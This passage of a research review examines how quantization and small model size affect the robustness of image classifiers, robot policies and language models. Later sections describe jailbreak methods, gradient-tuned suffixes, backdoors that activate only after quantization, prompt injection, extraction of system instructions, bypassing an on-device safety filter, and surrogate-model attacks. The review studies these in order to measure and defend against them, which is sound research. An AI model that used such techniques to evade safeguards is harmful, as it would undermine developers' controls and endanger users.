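Bouguerra and colleagues explain both results by comparing quantization to a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from a signal and keeps the broad pattern. Before choosing a label, the model represents a photo as a list of several hundred numbers. The researchers used singular value decomposition to re-express these lists as components, ordered by how much each varies between photos. Rounding adds errors to every component. An error of 0.05 is small compared with the variation in a component that varies by 2, but larger than the variation in one that varies by 0.03.

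The researchers found that the ratio of signal to rounding error fell steadily from the strongest components to the weakest. Quantized models classified photos better than the originals when using only the eight strongest components, but worse when using only those beyond the 64th. The researchers argue that the strong components represent coarse features such as overall shape, and the weak ones represent texture and other details. On this account, a quantized model relies less on details, so it is less sensitive to noise, which mostly affects them, and to blur, which removes them. But recognizing a sketch or an unusual photo may require those details.

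The measurements support the first half of this explanation better than the second. They rank components by how much they vary between photos, not by how finely they vary within a photo. Changes in brightness and contrast also affect the whole image, so a filter for fine detail does not obviously help with them.

The experiment's design leaves other explanations open. The noise tests used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while the natural-shift tests used the harder ImageNet variants. Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization has larger effects, good and bad, on harder tasks, so the different results for noise and natural shift could partly reflect the different datasets. Half of the 16 methods involved further training on a small set of captioned images, which may account for some of the gain. The comparison also left out quantizations that went badly. Across the whole study, 44 percent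 of evaluations of post-training quantization showed a relative loss of more than 5 percent, as did 25 percent of those with quantization-aware training.

Quantization also made the models rely more on backgrounds. The researchers used photos of animals in typical and untypical surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow and one on grass, and measured the relative gap in accuracy between the two. Simple post-training quantization widened the gap by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that spreads extreme values over many numbers before rounding them caused no significant change at 8 bits but widened the gap by 4 points with 4-bit weights.

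### Clean accuracy holds while robustness falls

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, found the opposite effect on noisy photos. They rounded only the weights of image classifiers for robots, without calibration data. The table gives results for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. The last column is the average over contrast changes and three kinds of noise, all at the highest severity.

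| Weights | Correct on clean photos (%) | Correct on corrupted photos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.85 | 33.96 |
| 4-bit | 78.94 | 29.49 |
| 3-bit | 73.61 | 12.05 |
| 2-bit | 4.61 | 0.21 |

Testing the 4-bit model only on clean photos would show a loss of less than 1 point, but the model lost 4.5 points on the corrupted photos. The 3-bit model lost 6 points on clean photos and 22 on corrupted ones. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected these corruptions because they caused the largest losses, so the losses in the table are larger than is typical.

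They also used PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a model on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. DeiT-Small classified 96.4 percent of images in the training styles correctly both before and after 4-bit quantization. When sketches were the untrained style, quantization lowered its accuracy on them from 68.6 to 64.6 percent.

To repair the models, they added a small trainable correction to the last layer. This layer multiplies the model's description of the image, $u$, by a table of quantized weights, $W_q$, to get a score for each class. The correction changes the scores to

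$$z = \left(W_q + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)u$$

Here $A$ reduces the description to $r$ numbers, $B$ turns these into an adjustment for each class, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers trained only $A$ and $B$. For the ImageNet-C tests, they used 5 percent of ImageNet's training photos, none corrupted. The correction added about a third of a megabyte to a 26-megabyte model.

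It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to contrast changes, but only 0.4 of the 4.3 points lost to Gaussian noise. On the PACS sketches it recovered 1.2 of 4 points. A smaller, 6-kilobyte version recovered 0.8 points, and a manufacturer could send a file that small to robots already in use, even over a slow connection.

Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to quantization. Quantizing ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, shrank its file by only 7 percent and lowered its accuracy on one kind of noise by only 0.15 points, yet the correction raised its accuracy by 7.4 points. Applying the same correction to the full-precision model would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training, but *Recti-Q* does not report that comparison.

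Cha and colleagues tested a different repair on quantized models and a full-precision model. Their method adjusts the average and spread of the activations as inputs arrive, so that the activations fit the quantizer's fixed range again. On ImageNet-C it raised the accuracy of every quantized model by more than 6 points, but it also raised the full-precision model's accuracy by 3.8 points. A large part of the gain was therefore available without quantization.

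### Robot policies that look intact

A robot's errors can build up, unlike those in classifying separate photos, because each movement changes the next camera image. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) quantized four robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The experiments covered more than 180,000 simulated task attempts.

The standard benchmark, LIBERO, has 40 tasks. A harder version, LIBERO-plus, changes the camera angle, lighting, background, wording of the instruction, arrangement of objects or starting position of the robot, or adds sensor noise. Each change has five levels of difficulty. Bukhari and colleagues ran the original and quantized policies on the same perturbed tasks to separate failures caused by quantization from those the original policy already had.

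They compared several ways of rounding the weights. Plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest level. AWQ and GPTQ are general methods that use calibration data to reduce the effect of rounding, while ActQuant and QuantVLA are designed for robot policies. The table shows selected results.

| Policy and method | Standard tasks, original (%) | Standard tasks, quantized (%) | Perturbed tasks, original (%) | Change on perturbed tasks (points) |
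|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding, 4 bits | 96.5 | 96.9 | 86.6 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 4 bits | 97.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 3 bits | 97.0 | 94.5 | 82.9 | −5.3 |
| π0.5, plain rounding, 3 bits | 97.0 | 95.7 | 82.9 | −4.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 4 bits | 96.6 | 95.4 | 73.0 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, plain rounding, 4 bits | 93.0 | 93.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, 4 bits | 93.0 | 92.8 | 78.2 | −4.2 |
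| UniVLA, plain rounding, 4 bits | 92.7 | 92.1 | 52.5 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA, AWQ, 4 bits | 92.7 | 92.0 | 52.5 | −4.3 |

QuantVLA is the clearest example of a loss that standard tasks don't reveal. It left GR00T's success rate on standard tasks almost unchanged but reduced it by 4.2 points on perturbed ones. Nearly all of this loss came from two of the four task groups. Changes in camera angle caused the largest loss of any perturbation type, at 10.8 points.

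The loss also grew with difficulty. At the easiest level, the quantized GR00T succeeded slightly more often than the original (88.8 percent against 87.0). At the hardest level, it succeeded in 43.8 percent of tasks and the original in 56.2 percent. Theory predicts this pattern for quantization, although no attacker designed these perturbations.

Bukhari and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the losses on perturbed tasks could be due to chance. The test counts only tasks where one version succeeded and the other failed. If quantization made no difference, each version would succeed on about half of these. On GR00T's 2,016 perturbed tasks, a loss of 4.2 points means that about 85 more tasks went from success to failure with QuantVLA than from failure to success.

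When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so *LoopQ* uses Holm's correction. With ten comparisons, for example, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. OpenVLA-OFT's 1.0-point loss under AWQ was significant before this correction but not after. The results for single kinds of perturbation are uncorrected. For general methods on π0.5 and GR00T, 3 of 56 of these results were significant, about what chance would produce.

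The number of attempts also limits how small a difference a test can detect. QuantVLA's developers reported a gain of 1.5 points from 200 attempts, but a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points. With 2,000 attempts, Bukhari and colleagues measured a loss of 0.2 points. Their tests on perturbed tasks can detect only differences of about 2 to 2.5 points or more, so they may have missed smaller losses.

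A simpler test, measuring how much quantization changes the robot's movements on recorded images, did not predict these losses. On π0.5, 4-bit ActQuant and AWQ changed the movements by similar amounts, 3.3 and 3.6 percent, but only ActQuant's success rate fell under perturbation. The test also did not predict a server crash in one configuration of AWQ, which happened when a single activation became too large for its number format. The 68 attempts that could not run were counted as failures.

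### What could reconcile the results

Cha and colleagues explain how quantization can harm accuracy on shifted inputs while leaving it almost unchanged on clean ones. A classifier chooses the label with the highest score. If "dog" beats "wolf" by 3 points on a clear photo and rounding from quantization can change this lead by at most 1 point, the label stays the same. In fog, the lead might shrink to 0.5 points, and a rounding error of the same size can then change the label.

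Two other findings fit this account. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compared a network that withstood quantization with one that did not. Even at full precision, the first tended to do better on corrupted images, perhaps because its chosen answers already had larger leads over the alternatives. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, found that a quantized model can keep its accuracy on tables of personal data even though reversing a decision takes different changes to a person's details than it did before quantization.

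Small margins between the top two classes explain why quantization lowers accuracy on shifted inputs, but not why it would raise accuracy on noisy ones. Another cause, such as the filtering effect or the additional training, must contribute to any improvement.

Bit width accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Bouguerra and colleagues report gains on noisy images for 8-bit models, while *Recti-Q* reports losses for models with 4 bits or fewer. In *LoopQ*, plain rounding to 8 bits raised success on perturbed tasks by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all five comparisons. These increases are too small to establish a benefit, but they make a serious loss at 8 bits unlikely for those policies. At 3 bits, every method tested in *LoopQ* and *Recti-Q* lost robustness.

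The type of shift does not fully explain why results differ between experiments. Bouguerra and colleagues found gains for a set of corruptions that included Gaussian noise and contrast changes, while Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found some of their largest losses on the same two. The experiments also differ in bit width, severity, dataset and training after quantization, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

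Calibration can affect robustness when it fixes the range of the activations. Cha and colleagues found that corrupted photos shifted activations away from the range measured on clean photos. At 6 bits, this shift reduced resolution by at least half a bit in a fifth of the channels they examined. QuantVLA also fixes its activation ranges, using the first requests it receives, which might contribute to its loss of robustness. But ActQuant loses robustness too, even though it computes new ranges for each request. Bukhari and colleagues say they cannot attribute either method's losses to the rounding of activations alone.

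*LoopQ* found that AWQ and GPTQ, which use calibration data to choose the weights, were not significantly more robust than plain rounding on any policy. On UniVLA, AWQ was 2.4 points worse.

The model family matters because some models have more spare capacity. Bouguerra and colleagues randomly removed weights from their models and found that the models that tolerated this well also tolerated quantization well, with a correlation of 0.91. Both size and training data affected this tolerance. One small model trained on carefully filtered data tolerated quantization better than a larger model trained on noisy web data.

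UniVLA was the only one of the four robot policies that clearly lost robustness under general 4-bit quantization methods. It chooses its movements from a fixed set of codes, whereas the other three produce continuous values. It may be more sensitive because a small error can change which code it selects. It was also the weakest policy on perturbed tasks before quantization, so more of its decisions were probably close enough for a small error to change them.

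### Changing the engine and the chip

Moving a model from a server to a device usually means running it on a different inference engine. *LoopQ* shows that this can matter as much as quantization. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit π0.5 file on their own engine and on ActQuant's. On standard tasks, it succeeded in 96.5 percent of attempts on their engine and 97.0 percent on ActQuant's, but on perturbed tasks the rates were 86.6 and 82.9 percent. Anyone who had compared a quantized model on one engine with the original on the other would have attributed this 3.7-point difference to quantization.

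About half of the difference may come from how the engines use random noise. π0.5 plans a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. Bukhari and colleagues' engine draws new noise each time, while ActQuant's reuses the same noise, so an uncertain robot may repeat a failed movement instead of trying another. When Bukhari and colleagues fixed the noise on their engine, success fell by 1.8 points. The remaining difference was largest for reworded instructions and sensor noise, which suggests that the engines prepare text and images differently. Neither follow-up result was significant after Holm correction.

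The choice of chip mattered less. Bukhari and colleagues ran identical model files on two data-centre processors, Nvidia's H100 and L4, and on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built into robots. The outcomes agreed in 90 to 99 percent of attempts. The 16-bit π0.5 succeeded in 87.3 percent of perturbed tasks on the H100, 86.5 percent on the L4 and 87.3 percent on the Thor. This comparison tests the effect of running a model locally or in the cloud more directly than comparisons of compressed and uncompressed models do. But with only 252 perturbed tasks per machine, the researchers could confirm only losses of about 5 percentage points or more. The Thor also has 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone.

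## Experiments on small and compressed models under adversarial inputs

Noise and bad lighting trigger a compressed model's errors only by chance, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that cause them. A local model might be less robust to such attacks than a cloud model because its developer compressed it or because it was small to begin with. Researchers test the effect of compression by attacking a model and its quantized copy in the same way. They test the effect of size by attacking models with different numbers of parameters, though these models usually differ in their training too.

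Most of these experiments use language models, and many use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, rather than a third party as in prompt injection.

### Quantized code generators

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, found that quantized models often cope with altered inputs better than the originals. They tested 12 models that write computer code, from 350 million to 33 billion parameters, at 4 and 8 bits. Each model received short Python problems in their original wording and after one of three changes:

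- Up to five random letters became capitals.
- Some words became synonyms.
- A translation model turned the problem into German and back into English.

An answer was correct if the code passed all the tests for that problem. Fang and colleagues then compared how much each version lost:

$$\text{RRS} = \frac{\text{clean}_o - \text{altered}_o}{\text{clean}_q - \text{altered}_q}$$

Each term is the share of problems solved by the original model ($o$) or the quantized one ($q$). If the original model's share falls from 60 to 54 percent and the quantized model's from 59 to 55, the score is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. A score above 1 means the quantized model's share fell by less.

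The quantized model was more robust in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59 percent) and the original in 54 (42.86 percent), with 7 ties. If quantization made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The comparisons also reuse the same models and many of the same problems, which weakens the evidence further.

The result also depended on the problem set. According to the paper's conclusion, quantized models were more robust in 59.72 percent of comparisons, which matches the 72 comparisons on MBPP. On HumanEval, they were more robust in 22 of 54. Quantization tended to make models of 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust, but more often made those above 7 billion less robust. Some of the highest scores may come from very few problems, because HumanEval has 164 and a score of 6 can mean that the original model lost six of them and the quantized model lost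 one.

These changes are closer to distribution shift than to an attack, because nobody searched for the wording that would do the most damage. The study gives some reason to doubt that quantization always weakens a model, but it doesn't show how well quantized models resist a determined attacker.

### Refusals after quantization

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) tested compressed versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that they became less robust to adversarial text as the number of bits fell, according to the summary by Nakka, Mondal and colleagues in *LiteLMGuard* (2025). *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models on small devices, describes these models as far more susceptible to jailbreaks, but it bases this on earlier papers rather than on its own comparison.

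Newer measurements vary more. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with three quantized versions. Each test used 300 prompts, and another language model judged the answers.

| Version | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Complied with deceptive requests (%) | Followed ordinary instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
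| 16-bit | 14.67 | 42.67 | 83.33 |
| 8-bit | 13.33 | 47.00 | 80.33 |
| AWQ | 11.00 | 45.33 | 77.67 |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.00 | 53.67 | 82.33 |

Only the plain 4-bit version did clearly worse, mainly on deceptive requests. With 300 prompts, the 4-point rise in harmful compliance could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point rise in deception is less likely to be. AWQ, one of the rounding methods from the robot experiments, also normally stores weights in 4 bits. If it did so here, the rounding method mattered as well as the number of bits.

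Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception suffered more because those requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey. This fits the small-margin explanation from the noise experiments, because a model may be nearly undecided about such requests.

The same experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model shows that a model's breakdown can look like a loss of safety. When the model was compressed to 4 bits, its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 57 to 78 percent. But the share of incoherent answers, defined as those in which more than 30 percent of three-word sequences were repeats, also rose from 3 to 42 percent, and the share of coding problems the model solved fell from 41 to 9 percent. Many of the answers newly counted as compliant were probably useless to an attacker.

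In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, a study of jailbreaks, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) also ran a smaller test of quantization. They attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B and three quantized versions of it, made with 4-bit GPTQ, 8-bit GPTQ and AWQ. Quantization did not clearly make the model more vulnerable, and some quantized versions resisted the attacks slightly better.

These tests give little reason to worry about 8-bit quantization. At 4 bits, the outcome depends on the model and the rounding method, so a developer cannot assume that safety test results for the original model still hold for the 4-bit version that ships.

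### Attacks aimed at the difference

An attacker could look for inputs that work on the quantized version but not on the original. A developer who tested only the original would miss them. Agnihotri and colleagues tried this with a suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to the end of any harmful request. They used gradients to search for one suffix that would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B begin to comply, but not the 16-bit version. The software that runs the 4-bit model does not support gradients, so they put its rounded weights into an ordinary 16-bit model and computed the gradients there.

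The search used 24 requests and took three hours on four data-centre processors. The researchers then tried the suffix on 426 other requests.

| Version | Complied without the suffix (%) | Complied with the suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35.92 | 32.63 |
| 4-bit | 44.13 | 46.24 |

The gap grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often. The attack made the 4-bit model only about 2 points more likely to comply. These rates are higher than those in the earlier table because a different model judged the answers.

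When the researchers scored answers only by searching for typical refusal phrases, the 4-bit model seemed to comply with 80 percent of requests. This cruder method greatly overstated the attack's success, because the suffix had often removed the refusal wording without producing harmful content. Attack success rates from studies that score answers this way are probably too high.

An attacker could also tamper with a model before anyone downloads it. *LiteLMGuard* describes a 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave and then repaired it so that it behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved again after quantization. Someone who checks the published model and then quantizes it for a laptop could therefore miss the misbehaviour. A cloud provider that quantizes a downloaded model takes the same risk.

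### Small models under jailbreaks

In their main study, Yi and colleagues tested 13 models with under 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. They first asked harmful questions directly, then used five kinds of jailbreak: suffixes tuned with gradients, words hidden in ASCII art, requests nested inside fiction, prompts refined by a genetic algorithm, and translation into less common languages. They used Llama-Guard-3, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, to judge the answers.

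The researchers conclude that security tends to fall as models get smaller. The overall averages give this some support, since the jailbreaks succeeded in 31 percent of attempts on the small models and 25 percent on the larger ones. But the pattern does not hold within model families, where the models have the most in common.

| Family | Parameters | Average jailbreak success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 34.3 |
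| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 23.5 |
| MiniCPM | 1 billion | 35.9 |
| MiniCPM | 2 billion | 29.9 |
| MiniCPM | 4 billion | 35.1 |

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the larger models were easier to jailbreak. One possible reason is that some jailbreaks work only if the model can understand them. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 64 percent of direct questions but to only 9 percent when the attack hid a word in ASCII art. Yi and colleagues found that it often produced meaningless phrases, which the judge classed as harmless. A low success rate on that attack therefore does not show that the model would refuse.

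Training affected the rate of harmful answers more than size did. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 6 percent of direct questions, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same size and architecture, did so for 47 percent. Its developer made it by distillation, training Llama 3 8B on the reasoning of a much larger model. Yi and colleagues suggest that such training can make a model refuse less if the examples include too little about safety. Developers often make local models this way, so a local model could lose its safeguards even if it were as large as a cloud model.

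*SecuDevSLM*, a preprint, describes tests of 58 small models on phones, using 27 attack templates in 15 threat categories. Models with richer training data were more robust to one class of attacks, with diminishing returns, while overall model capacity mattered more for another class. None of these experiments compares a phone's model with one of the largest cloud models, and even the larger models in Yi and colleagues' study would fit on a good laptop.

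### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) varied size over a much wider range. The researchers turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, and used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for four of those tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct answer, so ordinary mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness. The strongest attack used gradients to tune ten extra tokens (word fragments) separately for each input.

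On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam detection, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task of choosing the longer of two words. Across four tasks, Qwen2.5 models showed some benefit from size on two, no benefit on spam detection, and no clear pattern on the remaining one.

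However, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because those versions had gone through safety training, which has more effect on larger models. Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. In each round, they attacked the model and trained it on the results. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, and the protection often carried over better to a new kind of attack. But each example took more computation to process on a larger model, and small models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation.

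These results agree with the theoretical prediction that size makes robustness possible without guaranteeing it. They also suggest that a developer with a fixed computing budget might do better to train a small model thoroughly than a large one briefly. Adversarial training takes place in a data centre before the model ships, so it isn't limited by a phone's processor.

Neither size nor training put the defender ahead. If the defender spends computation $D$ on adversarial training, the computation $A$ an attacker needs for a fixed success rate grows roughly as

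$$A \propto D^{k}, \qquad k < 1$$

If $k$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large ones might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The defender also uses this compute only once, before release, whereas this attack has to start again for each input.

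### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, which adds computation on the device or server for every request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the text in that passage and tried to get the model to answer 42 or to add 1 to the correct answer.

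As the models reasoned for longer, attacks on such tasks succeeded less often, and in many cases almost never. The same happened when a model had to find a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. The arithmetic test has clear rules, but it is often debatable whether a general answer about a crime breaks a content policy. Attackers could look for a phrasing that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them.

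Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the limit on each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the highest limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 percent of instructions planted in its input, compared with about 35 percent at the lowest. It also resisted about 80 percent of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, up from about 60 percent. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests at every limit.

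Longer reasoning is a slow defence on a small device. At 20 tokens per second, generating 16,000 tokens takes more than 13 minutes, while generating 100 takes five seconds. Zaremba and colleagues describe an attack that tries to make the model reason less, and a developer who limits reasoning to save battery could weaken the model in a similar way. The smallest model in Wu and colleagues' study had 7 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether longer reasoning protects a typical phone model, which has about 3 billion.

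Longer reasoning can even help an attacker who is able to read it. Suppose that each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals it at least once is then

$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this minimum is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend in practice. With a 14-billion-parameter model, about 90 percent of short reasoning chains were free of the planted instructions, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the longest.

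Many cloud providers hide a model's reasoning from users. When the model runs locally, the device's owner can probably read the reasoning, because it is produced on their own hardware. This matters if the owner is trying to extract an app developer's secret instructions. It matters less when the attack is a hostile email, because the sender can't see the reasoning and usually wants to change the assistant's final action.

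### The same model on a phone and on a computer

In *Is On-Device AI Broken and Exploitable?*, Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024) made an early attempt to compare models on a phone and on a server directly. They ran three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using quantized versions on a OnePlus 12 phone. Their server was a computer with a GeForce graphics card.

The phone versions did worse than the computer versions on tests of stereotyping, fairness and privacy, and gave more harmful answers to unethical questions. Some of the differences were large. For example, RedPajama-3B never agreed with any of a set of prejudiced statements about social groups when it ran on the computer, but agreed with several of them more than 80 percent of the time on the phone.

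The paper presents quantization as the only difference between the two set-ups, but the phone also used different software to run the models. Other experiments have found much smaller effects of 4-bit quantization, so differences in how the software formatted prompts or selected the words of the answer may partly explain the result. The scoring could also mislead, because it counted how often the model agreed, and a model that gave irrelevant answers would have scored as unprejudiced.

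*SecuDevSLM* reports a similarly large difference between two kinds of phone. For models with less varied training data, jailbreaks succeeded 85 percent of the time on Android and 10 percent on iOS. An operating system has no obvious way to change how readily a model refuses. The software that runs the model, the file format and the prompt template are more likely causes, and the robot experiments showed that changing the inference engine can matter as much as quantization. The difference can be attributed to the phones themselves only if all three were the same on both.

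### Why a cloud service can look safer than its model

A commercial cloud service's model is larger than a phone's, and it may also have had more safety training and be allowed to reason for longer. The service may also have filters that users cannot see.

Filters alone could account for a very large gap in attack success between local and cloud-hosted models. In Yi and colleagues' study, suffixes tuned with gradients succeeded against TinyLlama 72 percent of the time, but none succeeded when Llama-Guard-3 screened the prompts first. Comparing TinyLlama on a phone with a cloud service that ran it behind this filter would therefore show a 72-point difference, even though the model was the same. The true success rate with the filter is probably above zero, because Llama-Guard-3 also judged whether the attacks had worked and could have missed the same harmful exchange both times. Llama-Guard-3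 also has 8 billion parameters, far more than TinyLlama.

Yi and colleagues found that a jailbreak refined by a genetic algorithm succeeded in 58 percent of attempts against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka and colleagues recorded no successes with a jailbreak of the same name against a quantized version of that model on a phone. The studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, which could explain some of the gap. Because the attack improves its prompts by trial and error, the result could also depend on how much of that refinement the researchers did on the model they were testing.

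Comparisons between local and cloud models can be biased in favor of either one. Gradient-based attacks can be tuned directly on a local model but usually have to transfer to a closed cloud model, which makes the cloud model look stronger. Jailbreaks developed on popular cloud services may work less well on an obscure phone model. To separate a model's robustness from the attacker's level of access, researchers would need to attack both models with the same number of queries and the same tuning effort, first without filters and then with them.

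### A filter that runs on the phone

LiteLMGuard is a filter for local models that checks each request before it reaches the language model and blocks those that the model should not answer. It uses ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million parameters, small enough to run beside a language model on a phone. Nakka and colleagues trained it on 2,440 example requests written by GPT-4o, half of them acceptable. It correctly classified 97.75 percent of the test examples from this collection.

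They then tested the filter with seven small language models and 170 harmful requests from two other collections. On the 50 requests in one collection, the filter cut the share that Phi-2 answered without a jailbreak from 86 to 12 percent. For InternLM-2.5 and the 120 requests in the other collection, the rate fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent. The filter blocked every request nested inside fiction, but up to 18 percent of requests still got an answer when the genetic algorithm was used. The filter made little difference for Llama 3.2 on direct requests, because the model already refused nearly all of them.

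The check took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones, but single requests took up to 480 milliseconds on a Pixel 8. It was 94 percent accurate overall on the harmful requests, within 4 points of the best of five filters designed to run on servers. Most of those filters are more than 100 times larger.

That accuracy figure is not very informative, because every request in the test was harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The only acceptable requests came from the collection that GPT-4o wrote, where the error rates were 2 to 3 percent. A filter trained on such clear examples could block many more legitimate questions about, for instance, medicines or crime novels in everyday use. Nakka and colleagues also counted unsafe answers by looking for refusal phrases, the method that exaggerated the success of the suffix attack on Qwen3-4B.

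The tests also covered only two kinds of jailbreak, and did not include hostile instructions inside emails or web pages, where the user's own request is harmless. The developers did not train the filter against attackers. Someone who extracted it from the app could compute its gradients and look for wording that passes, and the phone's owner could bypass it by running the same language model in another app. The filter is more useful to a developer who wants to keep an app from giving ordinary users harmful answers.

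## Experiments on attacking a cloud model through its local version

A provider that puts a small version of its cloud model on phones may be giving attackers a good surrogate for the cloud model. The two versions often share training data, architecture or even weights, and anyone who extracts the small one can easily compute its gradients. If inputs that fool the small version also fool the large one, keeping the cloud model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to.

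Hong, Carlini and Kurakin measured this effect for image classifiers in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, the 2022 paper with the example of a filter for sexual images. They compared two games. In Game A, a provider trains a server model and lets the attacker query it. The attacker alters an ordinary photo and wins if the server model misclassifies it. Game B is the same, except that the provider also makes a local model and the attacker gets its weights. Only queries to the server count as a cost. The increase in vulnerability is

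$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins Game B}] - \Pr[\text{attacker wins Game A}]$$

This definition counts only the harm added by publishing the local model, so that harm is zero if attackers can already fool the server model every time.

### What the local model is worth to an attacker

Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of cloud and local models, with the local models made by six different methods. They attacked 1,000 test images per pair. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and send up to 4,000 queries per image.

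In the transfer attacks, the researchers altered the images using only the local model and sent them to the server model. They measured the result with the relative fooling rate:

$$\text{RFR} = \frac{A(S)-A(S^o)}{A(S)-A(S^s)}$$

Here $A$ is the server model's accuracy on a set of images. $S$ contains the original images, $S^o$ the images altered with the local model, and $S^s$ the images altered with the server model's weights. Suppose the server model is 91 percent accurate on the originals, 28 percent on images altered with the local model and 1 percent on images altered with its own weights. The rate is then (91 − 28) ÷ (91 − 1) = 0.7, so the attack with the local model lowers accuracy 70 percent as much as the attack with the server's weights.

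The query attacks used P-RGF, which estimates the server model's gradient by testing directions and uses the local model's gradient to choose promising ones. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where the server model was a ResNet50 with 91 percent accuracy. The transfer column shows results for projected gradient descent with ten steps.

| Local model the attacker has | Relative fooling rate | Average queries | Query attacks that succeed (%) |
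|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,047 | 28 |
| 8-bit quantized copy | 1.00 | 14 | 100 |
| Pruned copy | 1.00 | 15 | 100 |
| ResNet18, distilled from the server model | 0.70 | 752 | 85 |
| MobileNetV2, trained separately | 0.72 | 656 | 87 |
| SqueezeNet, trained separately | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67 |
| ResNet50, trained separately | 0.66 | 864 | 82 |

P-RGF sends queries in batches of ten, so an average of 14 means that the attacker usually needed only one or two steps. The averages appear to count each failed attempt as 4,000 queries. With no local model, 72 percent of attempts failed, which would account for 2,880 of the average of 3,047 queries. Those attacks would have needed more than 4,000 queries to succeed, so the true average without a local model is higher than the average in the table.

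By the definition above, publishing the quantized copy increased vulnerability by 72 percentage points, and publishing MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, increased it by 59. But attackers can also train a surrogate themselves, and the success rate for this case, shown in the last row of the table, is only 5 points below MobileNetV2's. By this comparison, publishing a separately trained local model adds little to an attacker's success rate. However, the comparison assumes that the attacker has the provider's training images, which is realistic for a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 but not for a company's private collection of banned photos.

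The results on ImageNet were similar. Without a local model, attacks took 2,559 queries on average and succeeded 38 percent of the time. Attacks using a quantized copy took 12 queries and always succeeded, while those using a separately trained MobileNetV2 took 1,841 and succeeded 57 percent of the time. The figures for pruned models conflict, with one table listing about 600 queries and 88 percent success and another listing 12 queries and 100 percent.

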